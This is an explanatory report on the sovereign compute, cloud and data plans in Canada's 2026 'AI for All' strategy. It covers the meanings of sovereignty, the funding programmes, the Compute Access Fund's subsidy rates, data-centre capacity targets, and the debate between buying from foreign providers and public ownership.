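# Sovereign compute, cloud and data in Canada's "AI for All" strategy

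## The strategy and the terms it uses

AI for All is Canada's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it on 4 June 2026 and promised new laws, investments and programmes over five years. The 50-page strategy document, the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, opens with a message from Evan Solomon, the minister of AI and digital innovation. It covers privacy law, school curricula, farm technology and hospital data as well as computing. Conservatives and independent experts called it "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026).

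The government sorts its plans into six "pillars", two under each of three aims. Trust covers Pillar 1, on protecting Canadians and their democracy, and Pillar 6, on alliances with other countries. Opportunity covers Pillar 2, on teaching people to use AI, and Pillar 3, on getting businesses and public services to adopt it. Sovereignty covers Pillar 4, on the foundations of a Canadian AI industry, and Pillar 5, on helping Canadian AI companies grow without moving abroad. The government links the three aims through adoption, reasoning that Canadians will not use AI unless they trust it, that the benefits come from use, and that Canadians will share in those benefits only with "a meaningful degree of sovereign control" over the infrastructure AI runs on.

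### Pillar 4 and its three foundations

Under Pillar 4, the government says sovereignty in AI depends on three things. The first is compute, cloud and connectivity, meaning processing capacity, the services through which people rent it, and the fibre and satellite links that connect it. The second is data, which the government wants to treat as "a strategic national asset", beginning with health data. The third is talent, the researchers and engineers whom other countries keep trying to hire away. The government discusses Indigenous peoples' data under Pillar 2 rather than in the data part of Pillar 4, and mentions shared AI training standards for that data and Indigenous self-determination over how people build and use AI in Indigenous settings.

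The government says much of this foundation lies outside Canada. Researchers in Canada rent foreign clouds to train their models, companies keep some of their sensitive data abroad, and the government runs its own operations on infrastructure that Canada does not own. In an earlier chapter, the government adds that factories abroad make almost all GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The worry is that foreign law may govern Canadian data and that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw a platform Canadians use every day. Carney said that AI "could be weaponised against us" if Canada goes on depending on technology it does not own (Global Government Forum, *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, 2026).

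The strategy follows a rule the government calls "build-partner-buy". Canada will build its key capabilities at home whenever possible, and will partner with trusted allies or buy what the market already offers when appropriate. One such partnership is the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026. The two countries plan to use common AI models and share digital infrastructure. The government offers no test for which capabilities count as key or when buying is appropriate, so a department that rents an American cloud and a department that builds its own could both claim to be following the rule.

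### Compute, megawatts and the cloud

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. An earlier federal programme, the *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, defines it similarly as the computational resources AI systems need for tasks such as processing data, running algorithms and training models. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and running the finished model also takes compute for as long as anyone uses it.

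Most of this work happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips originally designed for video graphics that carry out many simple calculations at once. Canadian firms build servers, networking gear and cooling equipment, but they depend on factories elsewhere for GPUs, as almost every country does. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found US-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had chip information. A data centre that is Canadian in every other respect can therefore still depend on American chip designs.

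Companies often do not publish how many chips they have, so governments and analysts tend to describe data centres by the electrical power they draw. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the largest AI data centre it tracked in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The Canadian government wants to support data centres that can each grow to at least 100 MW, roughly a tenth of New Carlisle's capacity.

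Megawatts are a loose measure of compute, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, distinguishes between the power used by the GPUs, by the servers that contain them, by all the IT equipment, and by the whole facility, including cooling and lighting. Each figure is larger than the one before, and the Canadian government does not specify which one it uses. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so two 100 MW data centres built a few years apart may offer very different amounts of compute. For that reason Epoch AI also measures capacity in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the peak performance of an H100, a GPU from the American company Nvidia. By that measure, the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.4 million H100s, compared with 100,000 for the leading sites in mid-2024.

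Few users own machines on this scale. Most rent cloud services, which are computing and storage supplied over a network by whoever runs the data centres. The biggest suppliers are called hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the market for rented infrastructure, followed by the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent. In the strategy, the government complains that "hegemons and hyperscalers" dominate AI, but it also expects hyperscalers to supply much of the compute that commercial users in Canada will need by 2030, and it welcomes their investment where Canadians clearly benefit. It plans sovereign compute as an alternative to the American clouds and is not proposing to remove them from Canada.

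### Four meanings of "sovereign"

Suppose a Toronto clinic keeps its patients' records in an Ontario data centre run by an American cloud company. CP24 (2025) reported that hospitals and clinics often store electronic records on cloud servers in Canada that typically belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Whether the clinic's records are "sovereign" depends on whether the term refers to where they are stored or to who runs the data centre.

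**Data residency.** The clinic has data residency because the servers are in Ontario. Residency means only that the data is stored on machines inside the country. Under the territorial principle, a state may claim authority over what happens on its soil, so Canadian courts can make orders about the building and what is in it. But residency does not prevent other states from claiming authority too. "Just because it's on Canadian soil doesn't necessarily provide the protection," Kumanan Wilson, a professor at the University of Ottawa, told CTVNews.ca in an interview that CP24 carried.

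**Ownership** can mean owning the building, the servers or the company. If a Canadian pension fund bought the clinic's data centre and leased it back to the American firm, the property would become Canadian but nothing would change for the patients. The owner that matters for legal purposes is usually the parent company, which buyers do not always check. The federal Buy Canadian procurement policy gives Canadian suppliers a price advantage in bidding, but Policy Options (2026) objects that it does not require bidders to disclose which country's law governs their parent company.

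**Who runs them.** The operator's staff install updates, manage accounts, repair faults and can switch the service off. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) calls control over this work "operational sovereignty", which it separates from legal rights over data and software and ties to being able to see what the systems are doing and direct them reliably. The clinic has little of this control, but it could regain some by encrypting the records and keeping the only key. *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, relies heavily on this point, because a provider without the key cannot give anyone readable records. The key would not help if the provider stopped the service.

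A data centre's location is a poor guide to who operates it. In Richardson and colleagues' sample, US companies ran 18% of the projects outside the United States, but 48% when measured by investment value. The researchers could confirm domestic operators for only 11% of that total value. These figures are rough because they come from public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, they include planned data centres, and 36% of the value has no known operator. They also combine all countries outside the United States, so they don't show how much of Canada's capacity US companies operate.

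**Whose law binds the operator.** A state may also claim authority over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The American firm operating in Ontario is therefore subject to both Canadian and US law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to order companies within US jurisdiction to produce data wherever they store it. The clinic's records are therefore not under jurisdictional control, which exists when only one country's law can compel the operator to hand over data or stop a service. Demands for "data sovereignty" in Canada are often demands for this kind of control. *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* (Fekete and Salloum, 2025) defines the term as ensuring that Canadian courts have exclusive authority over data within Canada's borders. A legal claim does not guarantee actual control, which depends largely on whether the company cooperates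 and on what agreements the two countries have made.

The government uses all four meanings in the strategy without separating them. Its complaint about data in foreign jurisdictions is about location, its complaint about infrastructure "Canada does not own" is about ownership, and its complaint about foreign cloud platforms is mostly about operators. It calls for Canada to build infrastructure "operated under Canadian control and Canadian law", which is the strictest of these standards and the closest the strategy comes to defining sovereign compute. The standards differ enough that the Toronto clinic already meets the one on location but fails the strictest one outright.

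"Sovereignty" is used so loosely that companies can sell products under whichever meaning suits them. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) calls "AI sovereignty" an ambiguous term and finds that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI all offer products under that heading. A Canadian hospital that wants sovereignty can therefore buy a product with that label from a large American cloud company.

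### From research funding to sovereign compute

Canada's first national AI strategy, the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2017, was mainly about people. It funded research chairs and supported three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Budget 2024 provided large-scale funding for computing, which then industry minister François-Philippe Champagne used to launch the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy on 5 December 2024 (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024). That programme had an AI Compute Challenge to support commercial AI data centres, a plan for public supercomputing, and a Compute Access Fund to help smaller firms pay for computing. AI for All continues all three. The Government of Canada's page for the programme describes the planned supercomputer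 as "Canadian-owned and located", a promise about ownership and location, whereas AI for All refers to control and law. Budget 2025, presented by Carney's government that November, added money for public AI computing, recruiting researchers and venture capital. The government also held a public consultation in 2025, and AI for All followed in June.

### The positions in dispute

The federal government wants more computing capacity that Canadians operate under Canadian law, while leaving room for foreign hyperscalers. ITIF recommends that Canada keep using global cloud providers under enforceable conditions and reserve the strictest controls for defence, intelligence and classified systems. Others want public bodies to own the infrastructure, because a private Canadian owner may have interests of its own. First Nations, who with Inuit and Métis are the Indigenous peoples recognised in Canada's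 constitution, claim authority over data about their peoples and lands, whichever country the servers are in. They base this claim on the principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP). In October 2026, Open Canada, an online magazine on international affairs, published a critique, drawing on First Nations data governance, about who Canada's sovereign AI is supposed to be for.

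## The government's case: computing capacity under Canadian control

The federal government's argument for sovereign compute begins with Canada's exposure to foreign pressure. Government departments, hospitals and companies in Canada rely on platforms owned by a few American firms. A foreign government that can restrict those platforms has leverage over Canada in a dispute, even if it never restricts them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* attributes Ottawa's increased concern to a trade war with the United States and the "Mythos kill-switch" moment of June 2026, when Washington forced the American company Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations and a former justice minister, said in the same piece that Canada does not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border".

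At a Montréal conference in September, AI minister Evan Solomon described the choice as building AI at home or "renting" it from the neighbours (Reynolds, 2026, *Build out artificial intelligence here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says*). Most organisations rent their computing, and the government doesn't object to renting as such, but it worries about depending on rented computing without an alternative.

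The government also argues that most small and medium-sized Canadian firms have no affordable domestic option, so they train, test and run their models on foreign clouds. As a result, it says, their payments go abroad and their most sensitive data and inventions end up outside Canadian jurisdiction. It also reports that nearly 70% of Canadian-led startups end up with headquarters in another country, but this is weak support for spending on compute. Elsewhere in the strategy, the government attributes these moves mainly to the pull of American customers and capital, which a data centre in Ontario would do little to change.

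### Why private money has to do most of the work

The Council on Foreign Relations expects compute that Canada owns to be smaller and probably costlier than what US hyperscalers rent out. It adds that money spent on building compute can't be spent on getting people to use AI. This objection is serious because few Canadian businesses use AI yet. Statistics Canada found that about one in eight (12%) had put it to work in making their products or delivering their services in the year to mid-2025.

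The government wants public money to start projects that private investors then mostly pay for. Data centres cost so much that it has little choice. Meta has committed $13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta. Bell, the Canadian telecoms company, has announced a $50 billion buildout that is to include a 1.2 GW data centre in Saskatchewan, according to Scott (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*. If all $50 billion went into that site, it would cost about $42 million per megawatt. At that rate, the $2 billion Ottawa committed to compute in 2024 would pay for about 48 MW, less than half the capacity of one of the large centres the government wants.

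The government can offer data-centre builders a dependable customer. Builders have to borrow heavily before construction starts, and lenders want to see long contracts with tenants who can pay. If the government signs such a contract itself, or promises to cover a tenant who defaults, the builder can borrow against that commitment. The public cost may then be small compared with the investment that follows. The government also counts on Canada's cold climate, which reduces cooling costs, and on a grid that gets more than 83% of its power from renewable and other low-emission sources.

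### Which money is new

Most of the federal money for compute predates AI for All. The strategy adds $700 million to the Compute Access Fund, one of several commitments that Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*, describes as top-ups to existing programmes. The government specifies no other new amount for compute in the strategy, but promises to "continue delivering" on more than $2 billion in existing investments.

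The new $700 million is easy to confuse with two amounts from the earlier programme. When the government launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024, it set aside up to $700 million for the AI Compute Challenge. It also had $705 million for a public supercomputer, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government opens $300-million AI Compute Access Fund in latest AI commitment*. The main sums, in Canadian dollars, are these:

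| Sum | Where it comes from | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| $705 million | Budget 2024 | Public supercomputer |
| Up to $700 million | Budget 2024 | AI Compute Challenge |
| Up to $300 million | Budget 2024 | Compute Access Fund, first phase |
| $200 million | Budget 2024 | Existing public computing systems |
| $925.6 million | Budget 2025 | Sovereign public AI infrastructure |
| $700 million | AI for All, June 2026 | Compute Access Fund, expansion |

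The four sums from Budget 2024 make up nearly all of the original $2 billion. Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* reported the $925.6 million in 2025. The supercomputer programme draws on both budgets but offers only about $890 million to whoever builds the machine. Adding the $925.6 million to the $705 million doesn't give the supercomputer's budget, because either the two sums overlap or a good part of the money is for something else.

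### The public supercomputer

The supercomputer is the most public of the instruments, since the federal government pays for it and researchers and small and medium-sized firms are to use it. The government promises to finish it by 2031 and calls it "world-leading", but gives no size in megawatts or chips. At Bell's rough cost per megawatt, $890 million would buy around 21 MW, or 2% of the capacity of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle. A machine of that size could still rank high among those open to university researchers, who normally cannot use companies' own clusters.

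The government opened applications on 15 April 2026 (*Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026). The call covers only the "build layer", which the *Program guide* from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) describes as running the hardware, systems and data centre. Training, user support and help with research belong to a separate "service layer". The winning applicant will therefore have the day-to-day operational control that matters for sovereignty, so the choice of applicant is at least as important as the data centre's location in Canada.

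Progress has been slow. Budget 2024 first included the money, and the government released details of the programme in the spring of 2025 and opened the competition almost a year later. That leaves under five years to choose a builder, find power and chips, and install a machine that is still meant to be world-leading when it starts.

### Commercial data centres

Companies need far more computing capacity than one research machine can provide, and the government relies on private builders to supply it. It helps pay for commercial AI data centres through the AI Compute Challenge. AI for All adds no money to the Challenge and says only that the programme will help bring "large-scale commercial sovereign compute" into service. The government has also supported buyers of compute, announcing $240 million in December 2024 to help Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses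 and governments, expand its computing capacity.

The plan for very large data centres has had a harder start. In December 2024, Justin Trudeau's government promised $15 billion in loans and equity for data centres backed by Canadian pension funds, hoping to spur $45 billion in projects. The Logic reported that the scheme never launched, and that Carney's first budget neither revived it nor gave Solomon new capital to offer developers. Solomon instead received a mandate to find promising projects and negotiate memoranda of understanding with the companies behind them. The government also said it planned to let the Canada Infrastructure Bank, a federal lender, invest in AI infrastructure.

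Solomon's department then invited proposals from 15 January to 15 February 2026. It wanted data centres with a planned capacity above 100 MW that would serve a broad range of Canadian clients, and only "qualifying Canadian firms and consortia" could apply, according to ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*. Projects with a clear path to completion had an advantage. The law firm Torys (2026) warned investors at the time that the government had given few details about how a memorandum of understanding would lead to support. Such a memorandum is usually a statement of intent, so a developer could sign one and still have no subsidy, loan or customer to show a bank.

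In May the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it was advancing work with TELUS, another Canadian telecoms company. TELUS's chief executive, Darren Entwistle, said that the company's first "AI factory", in Rimouski, Quebec, had sold out. TELUS sells this capacity, but his claim fits what buyers say about the shortage. When the strategy was released in June, the government was still "finalizing" its partnerships with developers. The developers had together proposed 850 MW of compute by 2030, which could grow to 2.3 GW if investors put in tens of billions of dollars.

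The strategy requires these centres to operate under Canadian control and Canadian law. It is unclear how strictly the government will apply this requirement, because the only detailed definition it has published is for a different programme, the Compute Access Fund.

### The Compute Access Fund, with a worked grant

The fund pays part of smaller companies' cloud computing bills. To apply, a company must be incorporated in Canada, have fewer than 500 employees, and have either revenue or a Series A investment (usually a startup's first large round of venture capital). It must also be developing an AI product or service, have a plan to sell it, and have an existing agreement with a compute supplier. Its eligible costs must be between $100,000 and $5 million.

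On 26 November 2026 Solomon announced new rates, under which the government will cover up to 80% of the cost if the supplier is "sovereign" and up to 50% otherwise, as Riehl (2026) reported in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*. A sovereign supplier has its incorporation, ownership, operations and decision-making in Canada, and stores and processes the data there. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, contrasts this with the fund's first phase, when customers of a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary could get the same 67% as customers of a Canadian-owned rival, as long as the machines and the data stayed in Canada. Meeting that condition alone now qualifies for only the lower rate.

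Suppose a 40-person company in Halifax makes software that reads heart scans and needs $1 million of computing. If it rents from a sovereign supplier, the government pays up to $800,000 and the company pays at least $200,000. If it rents from an American hyperscaler's Canadian subsidiary, the government pays up to $500,000 and the company pays at least $500,000. Under the old rules, the company would have paid about $333,000 with either supplier.

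The new rates let a sovereign supplier charge much more than a hyperscaler without losing the customer. If the Canadian supplier charged $2.5 million for the same work, the Halifax company would pay 20%, or $500,000, the same as it would pay the American subsidiary. But the public grant would be $2 million instead of $500,000. At any price between the American subsidiary's and $2.5 million, the company saves money by choosing the sovereign supplier, and taxpayers cover the whole difference in price. Solomon defends this as a temporary cost of getting sovereign suppliers started, arguing that more customers for Canadian providers "create the demand that supports investment". But if those suppliers don't become cheaper as they grow, the government will be subsidizing their higher prices indefinitely.

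The $5 million limit applies to a company's costs. At 80% of those costs, the largest possible grant is $4 million, up from the $3.35 million that ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* advertised for the first phase.

The fund has been slow to pay out. Applications for the first phase closed in July 2025, and the government announced the first awards, $66 million for 44 companies, in May 2026. It added more than $52 million for another 45 companies in November. The awards now total over $118 million, or about $1.3 million per company, and the fund holds $1 billion. At that average, the remaining money would help about 660 more companies, while the government counts over 3,500 firms in Canada that develop AI. The new rates will probably raise the average award, so fewer companies would get help. The current call is open only to health and life sciences companies and closes on 4 January 2027, according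 to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

ISED's spokesperson, Leela Polushin, told McIntyre that the definition of "sovereign" applies only to the fund's new subsidy, although "the principle is consistent" across government. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, called the definition the clearest so far and wants Ottawa to use similar criteria for federal contracts generally. Applying such criteria to the government's large data centres would remove much of the vagueness in build-partner-buy and exclude foreign subsidiaries from work that the strategy currently leaves open to them.

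### Fibre, satellites and chips

The government's other plans are much less developed. It wants more high-capacity fibre lines, on diverse routes, and more satellite links, so that one cut cable or one supplier's decision cannot isolate a data centre from its users. It also plans to strengthen chip design and manufacturing, starting with the Photonics Fabrication Centre, which it is spinning off from the National Research Council, the federal research agency. It promises secure digital systems for its own operations, including a sovereign cloud. "AI for All" gives no funding amount or completion date for any of these plans and does not say who would own the new fibre or satellites.

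Under the chip plan, Canada would still depend on American-designed GPUs, because photonic chips use light to carry data between machines and do not replace the GPUs inside them. The U.S. government could not order a Canadian-owned supplier to shut down as easily as an American cloud company, but it could still make the next generation of chips hard to get.

### How far 850 MW goes

The government says Canada will need about 5.5 GW of AI compute for commercial users by 2030, while acknowledging that estimates vary. The 850 MW its partners have proposed is about 15% of that. The full 2.3 GW would be about 42%, but the government gives no date for reaching it. If Canada reaches 2.3 GW in 2033, say, its needs will probably have grown well past 5.5 GW, and the share will be lower.

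Canada has about 300 MW of AI data-centre capacity today, according to a Boston Consulting Group report that Scott cites, so the partnerships' 850 MW would nearly quadruple the total if all of it were new. Another 4,650 MW or so would still have to come from elsewhere.

The government expects hyperscalers to supply much of that. By its own numbers, most commercial AI work in Canada in 2030 could still run on capacity outside the sovereign partnerships, and a good deal of it on American clouds. The plan makes most sense as a reserve for the work whose loss would hurt Canada most. A reserve of 850 MW might be ample for that, but the government has not said which work would get priority.

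Foreign companies need not supply all of the remaining capacity. Bell's 1.2 GW would supply another 22% of the 5.5 GW if it is not part of the partnerships and opens in time. However, Canadian ownership of a data centre does not guarantee Canadian customers. A Canadian developer can rent space to an American AI company, and often has good reason to, because a large foreign firm with a strong credit rating is a safer tenant than a local startup.

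### What the government has done since June

On 29 October 2026 Carney went to Mila, the Montréal research institute, to make an announcement about what his office called Canada's "AI digital sovereignty" (CBC, *Carney making announcement about AI and digital sovereignty*, 2026). AFP reported the same day that the state was becoming a shareholder in Cohere (*Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty*, 2026). Ottawa will invest up to $1.6 billion, and the funding values the company at $35.7 billion, according to The Logic. If both figures are in Canadian dollars, the government would own at most about 4.5%. A stake that small would not normally let Ottawa block a sale or a move abroad, so much depends on the promise to stay Canadian that came with the investment.

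The investment carries out another part of the strategy, in which the government argues that Canada should take equity in its best technology companies and keep the ability to build its own foundation models (the large models that other AI products are built on). It adds no megawatts, but it is more than twice as large as the new funding for the Compute Access Fund.

A week later, on 5 November, the government promised in Budget 2026 to "enable Canadian AI companies to access 500 [megawatts] of sovereign AI compute" through "backstops and offtake agreements". An offtake agreement is a commitment to buy a fixed amount of what a project will produce. A backstop is a promise to pay if somebody else fails to. The government has used similar tools for mining and carbon-capture projects, and Solomon was already considering backstops and offtake agreements for data centres in 2025.

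Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the 2024 compute programme, told the technology news site BetaKit that the pledge seems to address a "chicken-and-egg" problem. A startup cannot get computing without a long contract, and a data-centre builder will not accept a long contract from a startup that may not exist in three years. The government appears to be planning to group such companies and guarantee their purchases. Suppose ten startups each commit to 5 MW and two of them fail. The builder would still be paid for all 50 MW, and the government would owe money only for the 10 MW left unused, or less if it found new tenants, which should not be hard in a market this short of capacity.

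Because of that shortage, builders can currently choose their customers, so many of these data centres would be built without federal help. The guarantee would mostly affect who gets to use them. That is a good reason for the pledge, but it differs from the argument that public money is needed to get capacity built at all.

The government has not made clear whether the 500 MW is part of the 850 MW or additional to it. The 850 MW is capacity that developers have proposed to build, whoever ends up using it, while the 500 MW is capacity that Canadian AI companies are to get access to. The budget refers to "new financial tools" and to expanding capacity, which could mean additional data centres. But the 500 MW could also come from the centres already under negotiation, which are supposed to serve Canadian clients. If the 500 MW is separate, the total is 1,350 MW, about 25% of the 2030 need. If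 it is part of the 850 MW, the share stays at 15% and Canadian AI companies would use well over half of the sovereign capacity. Only the 15% figure is safe to use until the government clarifies this.

Scott reported that people in the industry saw promise in the pledge. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," said Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab, which helps explain why a discount from the Compute Access Fund is not enough for a company without a supplier. Jaxson Khan of Aperture AI thought Canada could gain a strong competitive advantage if it set the terms well. Mullin, who helped create the programme's predecessor, called 500 MW a reasonable target, large by today's standards but possibly only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Canada has not yet set the terms he and Khan have in mind: what the guarantees will cost, which companies will qualify, and when the first of them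 will get any computing.

In June, Global News had already listed timelines among five things missing from the strategy. The government set end dates of 2030 for the 850 MW and 2031 for the supercomputer, but almost no dates for the steps in between, such as signing the data-centre partnerships, choosing the supercomputer's builder or starting construction. A partnership that was "being finalized" in June 2026 could slip by two years without missing a published deadline, leaving little time to build a 100 MW data centre before 2030.

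## Two rival answers: buy selectively or own publicly

Ottawa wants private Canadian companies to build most of the country's sovereign capacity, backed by public guarantees and subsidies. Some critics think the government is trying to control too much. They would give special protection only to the few systems that need it and buy everything else from the best supplier. Advocates of public ownership think the plan leaves the government with too little control, since a subsidised company still answers to its shareholders.

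### Decide what to control and buy the rest

Lawrence Zhang heads policy at the Centre for Canadian Innovation and Competitiveness, ITIF's Ottawa affiliate. He calls sovereignty "sort of a magic word" and says it covers five separate problems: keeping data secure, keeping systems running, settling whose courts can demand access, owning infrastructure at home, and building up Canadian firms. A government that lumps these together, he argues, chooses a data centre because it is the most tangible answer. Zhang was moderating a webinar, which Lowey (2026) covered on 19 August in *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*. ITIF's staff page, *Lawrence Zhang*, lists no August webinar, so it probably took place on 9 June, five days after the strategy came out.

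In his April paper for ITIF, Zhang divides control of a cloud system into four parts. Technical control depends on who holds the encryption keys and who can log in. Operational control belongs to whoever administers the system. Legal control concerns how the provider must respond when a government demands data. Structural control is the customer's ability to leave. A department can have one kind without another. If it holds its own keys but has built everything on software that only one provider offers, nobody else can read its records, but it can't easily move them.

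Zhang would secure all four mainly through contracts. Government customers would hold their own keys, audit the provider, be told of foreign demands for their data and collect damages after a breach. Critical systems would have a tested fallback. Parliament would also pass a blocking statute, a law forbidding providers from obeying foreign disclosure orders that conflict with Canadian law. ITIF says the big cloud companies already offer most of the technical safeguards, but governments have failed to make them compulsory. It would keep the strictest controls for a short list of national-security systems.

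The economic half of the argument is that cloud computing gets cheaper and better as a provider pools more customers, so a Canadian copy would probably cost more and do less. ITIF compares the cloud to GPS, the American satellite navigation system, which Canadian banks, aircraft and phone networks use without anyone demanding a Canadian version. The comparison is weaker than it seems because a GPS receiver, unlike a cloud customer, sends no data to the system's American operator. Most receivers can also use Galileo, which the European Union built partly to avoid depending on an American military system.

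ITIF also warns that the United States, which has already complained about Canada's sovereign cloud plans, could respond to a ban on American bidders by shutting Canadian firms out of US public contracts.

### Is $2.3 billion too little to matter?

Graeme Harrison, who runs the Calgary data-centre company Simply Silicon, told the webinar that the strategy's $2.3 billion would not even serve as seed money for large-scale AI infrastructure. He compared it with Anthropic's last funding round, which he put at $85 billion. Jaxson Khan, who helped design the 2024 compute programme, said a real "domestic walled garden" would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and that most of the strategy's money is for getting businesses to use AI.

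Khan's estimate may be low. At the rough cost per megawatt of Bell's Saskatchewan plan, $10 billion would buy about 240 MW, less than a third of the 850 MW that developers have proposed. The government could answer that it never meant to pay for all of this capacity. Since the webinar, it has also added the Cohere investment and the 500 MW pledge. Harrison's comparison with Anthropic would be fair if Canada were trying to match the leading American labs, but protecting tax or health records takes far less computing.

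### Can law and contract do the job?

Josh Tabish of the Chamber of Progress, an American technology trade group, told the same audience that people overstate the danger of foreign access and give too little attention to encryption. Khan pointed to France and Germany, where companies use Microsoft and Google technology under local rules, an approach he calls "jurisdictional sovereignty". How well such arrangements would hold up against an American order is disputed.

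Tabish also said that Bill C-22, which the government is taking through Parliament, would weaken encryption and require cloud and AI providers to build in ways to intercept data. If he is right, the government is undermining the cheapest protection it has.

The best argument against buying is that a contract can't make a supplier deliver when the supplier's own government forbids it. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw its top models in June, encryption keys could not have restored access. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, warned soon afterwards that Europe risked "total irrelevance" without technology of its own, according to AFP's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026). Khan shares part of the worry, but he thinks a complete shutdown is less likely than a gradual loss of access in which Canadians wait longer for the newest models or never get them.

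A data centre in Ontario would not have brought the models back either. To keep working through a withdrawal, a customer needs a copy of some model that it can run without the developer's permission. Developers can provide one by publishing a model's weights, the numbers set in training, or by licensing a copy to run on the customer's own machines. The June withdrawal is therefore a better argument for holding copies of models than for owning data centres.

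### The speakers' interests

Microsoft and Cohere, which compete for government customers, made a similar argument at the Nrth festival in September. Microsoft's John Weigelt and Cohere's Michael Pelosi said that Canada should decide which parts of AI it must control instead of building everything at home, according to *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question* (Potter, 2026). Nearly everyone who made this case at the two events has a financial interest in which parts Canada chooses to control.

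| Speaker | Works for | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Zhang | ITIF's Ottawa affiliate | Microsoft Canada helped pay for his April paper; the Centre says it kept editorial independence |
| Josh Tabish | Chamber of Progress | Its backers have included Amazon and Google |
| Graeme Harrison | Simply Silicon | Sells data-centre capacity; gains from the faster approvals and lower taxes he asked for |
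| Jaxson Khan | Aperture AI; also a fellow at the University of Toronto's Munk School | Sells strategy advice, including on AI |
| John Weigelt | Microsoft | Rents cloud services to Canadian governments and companies |
| Michael Pelosi | Cohere | Sells AI models to governments that want an alternative to American ones |

Microsoft has pledged to spend $7.5 billion on Canadian AI infrastructure over two years, according to Policy Options, and a Canadian ownership requirement would make that investment harder to recover. Cohere would benefit if Canada counted models among the things it must control. Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026) reported in June that Cohere also has a deal with Bell and other Canadian companies to build sovereign infrastructure. Weigelt and Pelosi could therefore agree that Canada should choose but want it to make very different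 choices.

Harrison owns a Canadian data centre and could profit from a preference for Canadian suppliers, but he told the webinar that companies now seeking federal money had spent three years lobbying for sovereignty. His Calgary site has 12 MW of capacity and faces demand for about 60 MW, roughly half of it from Canadian customers. Canadian demand alone is about two and a half times what he can supply, which supports his view that builders need permits more than subsidies.

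Khan is harder to place in either camp. In March he and Sean Mullin proposed that federal and provincial governments pool their purchases of computing to help Canadian-owned suppliers grow, as Hemmadi (2026) reported. They also wanted Canada to back Cohere or develop open models with other middle powers. In a paper for the consulting firm Deloitte, Khan and Jancik warn that a vague idea of sovereignty could lead governments to pay for merely symbolic projects.

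### Public money, private control

The best-known case for public ownership is *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, which Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, wrote for the Globe and Mail in March, three months before AI for All. Ottawa's plan was then still the $2 billion compute programme, and Schneier and Sanders (2026) ask whether that money would create value in Canada or pass through to American technology companies. They don't think Canadian companies are a sufficient answer, because those companies also work for profit. They want universities and public agencies to build and run a Canadian model as a public service, like transit or water.

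Their example is Apertus, a model that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released in September 2025. The Swiss government helped fund it. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, or weights, perhaps a hundredth as many as the largest commercial models, and it cost a tiny fraction of what the big labs spend in a year. Anyone can download, run and build on it for free. Sanders and Schneier (2026) had already presented it in February, in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, as a counterweight to corporate AI.

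Schneier and Sanders care most about who makes the rules. They cite the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, and employees wanted to alert the police, but the company overruled them. With a public model, they argue, elected governments would decide openly when to report a user, which copyrighted works to train on, and who gets priority when computing capacity is short. A reader commenting on the post asked whether this would mean a state chatbot secretly watching every resident. Public ownership makes that question more pressing, because the state would both run the system and employ the police.

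Two other writers extend the argument from models to the wider industry. *Hewers of code, drawers of data* (Naing, 2026), an essay for the left-leaning Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, draws on the economist Harold Innis, who described Canada as a supplier of raw materials to larger powers. Alberta sends over 90% of its diluted bitumen to the United States for refining and buys the products back at a premium. Naing thinks Canada is repeating this with data, because American companies hold most of the model designs, chip designs and platforms that turn data into something valuable.

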